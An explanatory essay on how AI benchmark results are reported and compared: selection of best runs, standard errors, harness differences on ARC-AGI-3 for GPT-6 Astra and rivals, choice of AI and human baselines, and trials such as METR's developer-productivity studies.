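| Configurations tried | *c*(*k*) | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

The best of six runs will score below the true 65% only if all six do, which happens one time in 64. An auditor who examined the winning run would find nothing wrong with it, and could detect the problem only by knowing about the other five.

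In practice, some configurations are better than others, and choosing the best one is good engineering. Part of its lead is real and part is luck. The vendor can separate the two by running the winner again and reporting only the new score, or it can publish all six scores.

OpenAI made this kind of choice when it announced GPT-6 Astra, and disclosed it in a notice: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). ARC Prize tested the model at six effort levels. In the harness suited to OpenAI's models, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%. The headline figure was the 99.9% from the "high" setting, while the "max" setting scored 98.6%. Choosing the highest score added little here because all six were close to the ceiling, but readers can tell this only because ARC Prize published the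 other five.

### How uncertain is the score?

Even a vendor that tests only one configuration should say how much its score might change if the evaluation were repeated. The standard error estimates this as the standard deviation the score would have over many repeats of the whole evaluation. The score plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

To get the standard error of the refund agent's 65%, the vendor first works out a success rate over the three runs of each request, which is 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. It then takes the standard deviation *s* of those 100 rates and divides by the square root of the number of requests, *n*:

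standard error = *s* / √*n* = 0.403 / √100 ≈ 0.040, or 4 points.

The result is 65%, give or take 8 points. A common mistake is to treat the 300 runs as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 300), or 2.8 points. This is too small because runs on the same request tend to end the same way. All three runs agreed on 70 of the 100 requests.

The 4 points combine two kinds of chance variation. The first is between runs, because the agent may succeed at a request in one run and fail it in another. This variation is about 1.8 points for an average of three runs, estimated from the 30 requests with mixed results. The second comes from which requests ended up in the benchmark, and is about 3.6 points. The two combine as squares: 1.8² + 3.6² ≈ 4.0².

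More runs reduce only the first kind, so thousands of runs on the same 100 requests would still leave the standard error at 3.6 points. Writing 300 more requests and running each three times would cut the standard error to about 2 points. A standard error of 1.8 points is enough if the vendor claims only that its agent scores 65% on these particular requests, but any claim about refund requests in general needs the 4-point standard error. Even that figure assumes the benchmark resembles a random sample of the requests shops receive.

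A steady total can also hide changes in which questions an agent gets right. Leni's makers ran the agent four times on the 53 easiest questions of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. It got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right, but even the two closest runs had different outcomes on five questions, according to Dastidar.

Comparing two agents takes one more step. Suppose the refund agent solves 65 of the 100 requests and a rival solves 57, with one run each. Those totals could come from very different results on the individual requests.

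| | Similar strengths | Different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 55 | 35 |
| Only the refund agent succeeds | 10 | 30 |
| Only the rival succeeds | 2 | 22 |
| Both fail | 33 | 13 |
| Refund agent's lead | 8 points | 8 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 3.4 points | 7.2 points |

Only the requests on which the agents differ say anything about which is better. If *b* requests go to one agent alone and *c* to the other alone, the standard error of the lead is

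√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

With similar strengths, the lead comes from a split of 10 to 2, which two equally good agents would produce only about 4% of the time. With different strengths, the split is 30 to 22, which chance could easily explain. A reader with only the two totals would have to treat them as results on separate sets of requests. The standard error would then be 6.9 points, and the solid lead in the first column would look like noise.

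A paired comparison needs the result for every task from both agents. Dastidar could not make one between Leni and its underlying model on the spreadsheet tasks, because the model's score came from a public leaderboard. Leni's 11-point lead is large enough to be convincing anyway with 400 tasks, but a 2-point lead would not have been.

### Llama 4, Leni and GPT-6 Astra

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025 it allowed developers to test several unreleased variants in private and publish only one result. If a developer tested twenty equally good variants, the highest score would be, on average, almost two standard deviations above their true level, and the public would not know about the other nineteen tests.

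Llama 4, which Meta released that year, raised the further question of whether the tested model was the released one. Reports said that Meta had boosted the model's scores by publishing results from an internal version, which Meta denied. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged". He was well placed to know, but "fudged" doesn't make clear which results he meant or what was done to them. If Meta had registered the exact version it planned to test and release, outsiders could have checked the accusation.

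The company behind Leni announced a score of 77.6% on GAIA, or 128 of 165 questions. While preparing the paper, the team re-graded all 803 stored runs and found that the score mixed different rules for selecting runs. It used the best of three attempts at each question on the easiest level, a single attempt on the middle level, and results from more than one round of testing on the hardest level. Dastidar withdrew the score and instead reported 75.2% for single attempts and 83.0% for the best of all attempts.

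The correction lowered Leni's score from 77.6% to 75.2%. That put it just behind a rival, Genspark, which scored about 75.4%, instead of ahead. The 95% interval for Leni's score runs from 68% to 81%, so neither ranking was reliable. Dastidar describes the single-attempt rule as pre-specified, but the team applied it to runs that already existed, and a dated plan would have made that claim easier to believe. The team could correct the score only because it had kept every run, including the bad ones.

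OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra announcement on September 3, 2026, took it down, and republished it later that day with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies and found that some figures had changed again by the next day.

| Figure | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
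| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Most of these changes briefly made Astra look better, but others did not, such as the increases in two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the harness and the run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected the models people could use. It was considering restoring one original figure because the new one came from an effort level that customers could not buy.

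Noise is a reasonable explanation for some of the changes, but not a good one for Claude's FrontierMath figure. A ten-point drop is more than "a few", and Forlini notes that companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests themselves. A different source or setting seems more likely. Readers couldn't tell what caused the changes because the post did not explain them.

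Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model version, harness and grading often shift in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. They could do this in a short log under the announcement, giving the date, the old and new scores, the reason, and whether they made the same change for every model in the comparison. This would take almost no work, and OpenAI must already have had most of the information.

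### Results that nobody planned for

Carro and colleagues argue that a registered plan still allows exploration. It only shows which decisions came before the results and which came after, and evaluators may depart from it if they explain why. This is their response to the usual objection that researchers learn a lot from evaluations by noticing things they did not expect, such as an agent finding a strange shortcut or failing at something everyone thought was easy.

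Suppose the refund vendor notices that its agent solved 28 of the 30 requests about late deliveries. The evaluation covered a dozen kinds of request, and the best result of a dozen will tend to look good by luck, so the vendor should publish the finding with the label "exploratory". To turn it into a claim, the vendor can write a one-line plan, collect 60 new late-delivery requests, run the agent on them and report the result, whatever it is.

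Sometimes the plan is wrong, as the *Annals* editors said. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" needed fixing, even if it was part of a registered plan. Evaluators can repair such a grader, score every system again, including the baseline, and publish the old and new results side by side.

The hardest requirement to meet is a supply of fresh tasks. Once developers have studied an agent's failures on a set of tasks and adjusted the agent, a better score on the same set may not carry over to others. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding at the start which tests will guide development and which will be used only on the final model. On the first day, the refund vendor could set aside 40 of its 100 requests for the final test, though using only 40 would widen the interval around the final score.

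## Choosing the baseline when the comparison is another AI system

A registered plan stops a vendor from switching to a weaker baseline after seeing the results, but the vendor can still name a weak one in the plan. The refund vendor has at least four sensible AI baselines to choose from, and each comparison would measure something different.

| Baseline | Question it answers | How the comparison goes wrong |
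|---|---|---|
| Last year's model in the new harness | Is the new model better? | The vendor reuses last year's score, from last year's harness |
| The best rival product, set up as its maker recommends | Which product should a shop buy? | The vendor picks an easy rival, or runs a good one on poor settings |
| The same model in a plain harness | What does the vendor's own software add? | The vendor omits this test and credits its software with the model's work |
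| A simple method with the same budget | Is the complicated agent worth its price? | The agent gets more attempts or more computing time |

A claim that one model outperforms another should be based on tests that run both in the same harness. In the opening example, the harness accounted for six of the new model's seven extra points. If the claim is about products, each should be tested with its own harness, because that is what a buyer gets.

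Researchers who want to compare only how agents search for a solution must keep even more the same. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides 18 machine-learning research tasks for this purpose. It separates the search strategy from supporting software such as the code editor, so that researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the strategy.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3

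ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A table in OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for the new model, 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

These games take many moves, so a model's score depends heavily on what it can remember. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses that handle memory differently. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises conversations that grow too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

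The three scores in OpenAI's row came from different conditions:

| Model | Score | Harness | Effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter | High (the best of six) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard | Max |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard | High (the only one tested) |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the single test of Opus 5 to a short testing window. OpenAI's footnote discloses that Astra used the company's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but does not mention that the other two models used a different harness. Journalists repeated the comparison widely, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did so without the caveat.

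A table of scores by model and harness shows which scores a reader can compare. All the scores are for ARC Prize's semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. As TNW notes, that is still an enormous improvement, so OpenAI had a strong result to report without mixing harnesses.

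OpenAI had tried the two memory settings on Sol about five weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the settings raised Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%. But ARC Prize withholds the semi-private tasks from the companies it tests, so OpenAI could not have filled the empty cell without ARC Prize's help.

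Readers can only guess at Sol's missing semi-private score with these settings. It would be about 22% if the settings tripled the score, as they did on the public tasks, or about 33% if they added the same 25 points. Neither guess is very reliable, because Sol did better on the public tasks even though ARC Prize describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

Without that score, we can't tell how much of the 92-point gap between 7.8% and 99.9% came from the model. If we start with Sol in the Standard harness and change the model first, the new model adds 55 points and the new harness adds another 37. If we change the harness first, the guesses above give 14 to 25 points for the harness and 67 to 78 for the model. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because the memory settings seem to help Astra more than Sol, and those extra points come from the combination of model and harness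 rather than from either alone. Astra is far ahead in both calculations, but the model doesn't account for all 92 points in either.

### ARC Prize's case for one harness and OpenAI's case against it

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it barred custom-built harnesses from the official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had written software for one particular test. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 in a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

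A harness built for the benchmark can also make an older model look almost as good as a new one. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% this way, compared with 13.3% on the same public tasks in the Standard harness. The higher score is somewhat flattering, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort level and kept the better result. Even so, Sol's 7.8% is clearly a poor measure of what it can do with better software around it.

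ARC Prize argues that a shared interface makes comparisons across companies consistent, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only that interface.

OpenAI objects that the Standard harness handicapped Sol in a way customers would never experience. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and sells them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. With both of these harness behaviours changed, Sol scored higher and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

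There was also some doubt about whether the harness was neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, conceded that general settings are acceptable if any customer can switch them on, but still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

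OpenAI's argument seems right for anyone who plans to build on its models, since they can use the same settings. But it is also a reason to test Sol with those settings, and it doesn't justify a table that compares Astra's score with them to Sol's score without them. OpenAI also accepts ARC Prize's reasoning when it suits the question. In the same launch post, OpenAI compares how often different companies' models misbehave while operating a computer, and says it used a generic harness "for a fair comparison".

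By November 2026, which model came first depended on the choice of harness. The table combines scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with one score from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

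The 97.7% for Fable comes from a list with one score per model. The other two models' scores in that list match their adapter scores, so Fable's is presumably an adapter score too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, gives Fable's Standard score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which would leave the order of the models unchanged.

Fable leads Astra by about 11 points on the Standard harness, but Astra leads Fable by about 2 points with the adapters. The 2-point lead is weak evidence because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, and all three models are so close to the maximum that the test can now hardly separate them.

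ARC Prize now promises to report both results on its leaderboard, with labels. This settles the factual part of the dispute, because readers can see how much each model depends on its maker's memory features and use the column that matches their own plans. They still can't tell which model is better in general. Each company's adapter is different software, so the parity problem Chollet mentioned remains in the adapter column. Old scores also remain in circulation. In late November, ARC Prize's results page still listed 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column.

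### Weak baselines and simple methods

A baseline can be weak even when both systems are tested under the same conditions. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations such as those for the flow of air or water. Numerical methods can already solve these equations, and the main appeal of machine learning is speed. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim recommend comparing against an efficient numerical method at either equal accuracy or equal running time. Any solver runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer, so a speed-up means little when the slower program was also more accurate.

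For agents, the obvious simple method is to try again. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If attempts were independent, an agent with a success rate of *p* = 65% would succeed at least once in three attempts 96% of the time. The refund agent reached only 80%, because its failures clustered on the same hard requests. Retrying also requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Programming tasks often come with example tests that can be used for this, but a refund desk has no such check.

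*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared several elaborate agents with some almost trivial methods on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. One of the simple methods asked the model again, with a little more randomness each time, whenever its program failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost more than fifty times as much to run. Current models find such exercises easy, so the scores are out of date, but a comparison with simple methods is still worth demanding.

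A more recent benchmark shows why a simple baseline is useful even when the agents clearly win. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve hours and eight powerful processors to improve on the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks. They first verified each baseline by reproducing the published result. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the baselines by 10.4% on average.

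Most of the agents' changes were routine engineering, such as adjusting how fast a model learns or making it larger. When Zhong and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into seven categories, Claude Opus relied mainly on tuning settings (56%) and changing the model's architecture (44%), and ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare. Those figures don't measure how much each change contributed to the gain. A developer can measure the contribution of tuning by running a baseline that only tunes settings, with the same time and processors.

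The size of the gain also depended on how good the published model was. On a task that involved finding cone-shaped landforms in images of Mars, Opus raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4, largely by replacing the original detection model with another well-known one. That benchmark and one on electrical power grids account for more than half of the 10.4% average gain, and the mean for the other 18 is 5.4%. Beating the best published result is a modest claim if few people have tried to improve on that result.

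### Comparators in drug trials

Drug companies have also long been able to choose which rival drug to test theirs against. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. In about 90% of the 33 company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies had paid for them.

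The review points to several possible causes, including the dose, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the results. For example, a company can give the rival drug at a dose too low to work well, or raise the dose so quickly that patients suffer more side effects. Each trial may then be accurate about the comparison it made, and the problem becomes visible only when someone compares trials from different sponsors.

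Some of the contradictions may have innocent explanations. One drug can control symptoms better while another causes less weight gain, and each maker will study the outcome on which it expects to win. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. But a reader who sees only one company's trials gets the same misleading picture whether or not the explanation is innocent.

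When an AI company tests a rival's model, it sets the effort level, the instructions and the limits on time and cost, much as a drug company sets the dose of a rival's drug in a trial. This doesn't mean that nine out of ten AI comparisons favour the company that publishes them. OpenAI's launch table includes rows where Astra did worse than a rival. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an outside firm, Astra has 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 65.7.

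### Equal conditions

Running two models at the same settings doesn't always make the comparison fair. ARC Prize's Standard run of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. With reasoning effort set to "none", the run cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves. Two models at the same effort level may therefore cost very different amounts to run, and a spending cap could hurt the weaker model most. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but every published Astra run cost more than $17,000. If the limit did apply to earlier models, their runs had a smaller budget as well as a different harness.

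Other limits can have the same effect. On a test of exploiting recent software flaws, OpenAI's table gives 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold lead. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that figure.

The instructions each system receives can also affect the comparison. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code without unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the test, and the message resembles one that Codex users get anyway. On the benchmark's main set, Astra scored 53.3% with the message, and two Anthropic models scored 53.5% and 53.4%. With scores this close, the message could easily have changed the order, and a reader can't tell which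 way the result would move if every model had received equally good instructions.

Tuning is the hardest condition to equalise, because developers know their own systems best. Zhong and colleagues wrote extra guidance documents to push agents towards bolder research ideas. The documents raised Claude Opus's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1%, and that of OpenAI's Codex from 4.4% to 8.1%, so the gap doubled from 6 points to 12. But Zhong and colleagues disclose that they optimised the guidance heavily for Claude and then adapted it for Codex. A fair test would require similar tuning effort for each system.

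### What to disclose about the baseline

The refund vendor could cover all of this in six lines. Suppose its main comparison is with a rival product.

| Item | What the vendor writes |
|---|---|
| Why this baseline | The rival is the best-selling refund agent; we chose it before testing |
| Who ran it | We ran both agents ourselves in the same week |
| Harness | Each agent used its maker's current version, because customers buy the whole product |
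| Effort | Both used their default settings |
| Tuning | We spent three weeks adjusting our agent and one afternoon on the rival, following its setup guide |
| Budget | Twenty steps per request for both; 30 cents per request for ours and 12 cents for the rival |

The tuning line is embarrassing, so a vendor who has to write it may spend another week tuning the rival or ask the rival's maker to check the setup. Readers of the budget line may wonder how the rival would perform with 30 cents. The comparison can still be useful, but a buyer would want to know both facts.

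Such notes take little space, as OpenAI's launch post shows. For HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI says that it ran the Claude models itself under the intended procedure, names the model that did the grading, and explains what happened when Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question. The ARC-AGI-3 row needed one more sentence, saying that the scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from the Standard harness. OpenAI could also have printed Astra's 62.7% beside those scores and put the 99.9% on a separate line, with dashes there for models that had no score in that harness. The table already used dashes for dozens of other missing scores.

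## Choosing the baseline when the comparison is people

In the opening example, the shop's refund staff scored 90% on the vendor's 100 requests. Suppose five employees each handled all 100 requests once and got 97, 94, 92, 89 and 78 right, and that every request was handled correctly by at least one of them. A later version of the agent scores 93%.

| Human baseline | Score | Agent at 93% |
|---|---|---|
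| Average employee | 90% | 3 points ahead |
| Median employee | 92% | 1 point ahead |
| Best employee | 97% | 4 points behind |
| Requests that at least one employee got right | 100% | 7 points behind |

The same five people produce all four baselines. The vendor could also have tested temporary workers, taken away the policy manual or set a time limit, and the claim "better than humans" would apply to those tests too.

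Changing only how people are tested can change whether an AI model outperforms them. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *HumanVQA* with questions about images, a simpler task than agents usually face. Participants got 67% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the first condition and only 6 did in the second.

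### "Humans can solve 100%" on ARC-AGI-3

Before launching its benchmark of puzzle games, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got no instructions and one attempt at each game, which staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes.

About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or dropped the rest. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule. Like the last row of the table above, the statement describes what a group can do collectively. It doesn't mean that any one person solved all the games, or that most people could solve a particular one. If only one person in five can solve a game, a group of ten will include at least two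 solvers 62% of the time.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players of the easiest game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest.

The benchmark's score also depends on how many moves a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among the people who completed it, and calculates

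level score = (median finisher's moves / player's moves)².

A cap limits the credit for beating the median. A player who needs twice as many moves as the median finisher gets 25% for the level, and one who never finishes it gets 0%. Later levels count for more, so a player who completes the first three levels of a five-level game at the median pace scores 40%.

OpenAI estimated from the official game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This is compatible with the claim that "humans can solve 100%", because most attempts ended before the last level, and about half the people who finished a level needed more moves than the median.

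The 100% figure shows that people can work out the games without training, so an AI that fails them lacks an ability that at least some people have. The 48% figure is the right baseline for comparing an AI with a typical member of the public. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's memory settings, which is far below 100% but about four-fifths of the average tester's score. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure and doesn't explain how it calculated the 48%, but ARC Prize has published recordings of all 342 attempts, so other researchers can check the figure.

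A baseline that includes only the people who finished is harder to beat on difficult levels, because mostly the stronger players finish them. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its maker's memory features, used fewer moves than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. That median covers only the people who finished each level. On a level that most testers never completed, the median tester didn't finish, so the wording slightly understates the result.

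ARC Prize used the second-best player as the baseline, then switched to the median because one lucky run could set a standard that even a good player would struggle to match. The switch and a higher cap on level scores together added only about half a point to scores.

Pay may have affected the human results too. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, which suggests that many people gave up long before the time limit. They lost only a possible $5 bonus by moving on to the next game. ARC Prize excluded participants who rushed through the games with little effort, but a larger bonus might still have raised the average.

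### Doctors without a search engine

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) present MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. They tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or physician starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model answers from the case file. Using OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly in an economical configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The 21 physicians who took part averaged 19.9% correct.

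The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. The rule made sense because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but it also took away tools that doctors use every day. A list of blocked websites might have been a better compromise, although search engines can show AI-written summaries.

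Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that doctors normally consult colleagues and textbooks and refer difficult cases to specialists, and that no single doctor could realistically master such a wide range of cases. They ask whether an AI system should instead be compared with a whole hospital team. They also point out that none of the patients was healthy, so the test couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there.

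The physicians also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's headline scores cover all 304. This probably didn't favor the AI, which tended to do better on the 56. The researchers set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians averaged about 12 minutes per case, and the best scored 41%. Some might have done better at a slower pace.

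The results support the claim that MAI-DxO far outperforms generalists who work alone and from memory on hard published cases. The 60-point gap probably wouldn't disappear if the doctors could look things up, but nobody has measured how much it would shrink. The abstract describes the result as "four times higher" than that of generalist physicians and doesn't mention these restrictions. The introduction omits the word "generalist" and describes the system as beating "experienced physicians".

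The comparison with doctors also shows little about what MAI-DxO adds to the underlying model. With a short, simple prompt, o3 alone scored 78.6%, already about four times the physicians' average. MAI-DxO's clearest advantage over o3 was cost. Its economical configuration ordered about $2,400 of tests and visits per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone.

### Developers with and without AI

Many vendors claim that their agent makes people faster. The natural baseline for this claim is similar work by the same people without the agent. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, used this baseline in a randomised trial with experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

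Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and completed 246 of them. Before starting a task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025. They earned $150 an hour, typically recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took.

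| Source of the figure | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The developers worked more slowly with AI but believed afterward that it had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment solves this problem by comparing two sets of tasks that differ, apart from chance, only in whether AI was allowed.

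Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% figure to other settings. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the tools are now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

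METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. As agents improve, it will probably become harder to find people willing to serve as the baseline.

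Asking people is much easier. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard, and that these add little value but count as saving a lot of time, even though people wouldn't have spent that time without AI.

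METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey covered different people and newer tools than the trials, so its higher figures aren't necessarily wrong, but the answers alone can't show how much of the reported gain is real.

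A testimonial is weaker evidence than such a survey. Suppose a shop manager says the refund agent has made her team twice as fast, and the vendor puts this on its website. She may be sincere, but nobody timed her team on similar requests without the agent, and the vendor picked her from all its customers. Fifty more testimonials wouldn't help much, because people's errors don't necessarily cancel out. In METR's first trial, the developers and both groups of experts were, on average, wrong in the same direction.

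The shop could test the manager's claim by randomly assigning incoming requests to staff with or without the agent for two weeks, then comparing the time per request and the number of mistakes. This would replace her guess about what would have happened without the agent with a measurement.

### The best expert and the paid professional

Two newer benchmarks use stronger human baselines. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. They recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read up on the problem for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, with the same coding agent and computing budget as the models, and the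 best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline for each task is typically the best of about three attempts, while the model's figure is the average of six runs. This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, which makes the claim that it beat the experts more convincing. But the best expert's result tends to improve as more people attempt the task, just as the best of several runs tends to improve with more runs, so readers need to know how many people tried.

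The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal doesn't show whether a model beats an expert who works with one. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted the harder version and might also have been less efficient on it, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound on how the model compares with the experts.

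*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses work that professionals had already completed, in most cases for paying clients. Its 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, come mainly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each includes the instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

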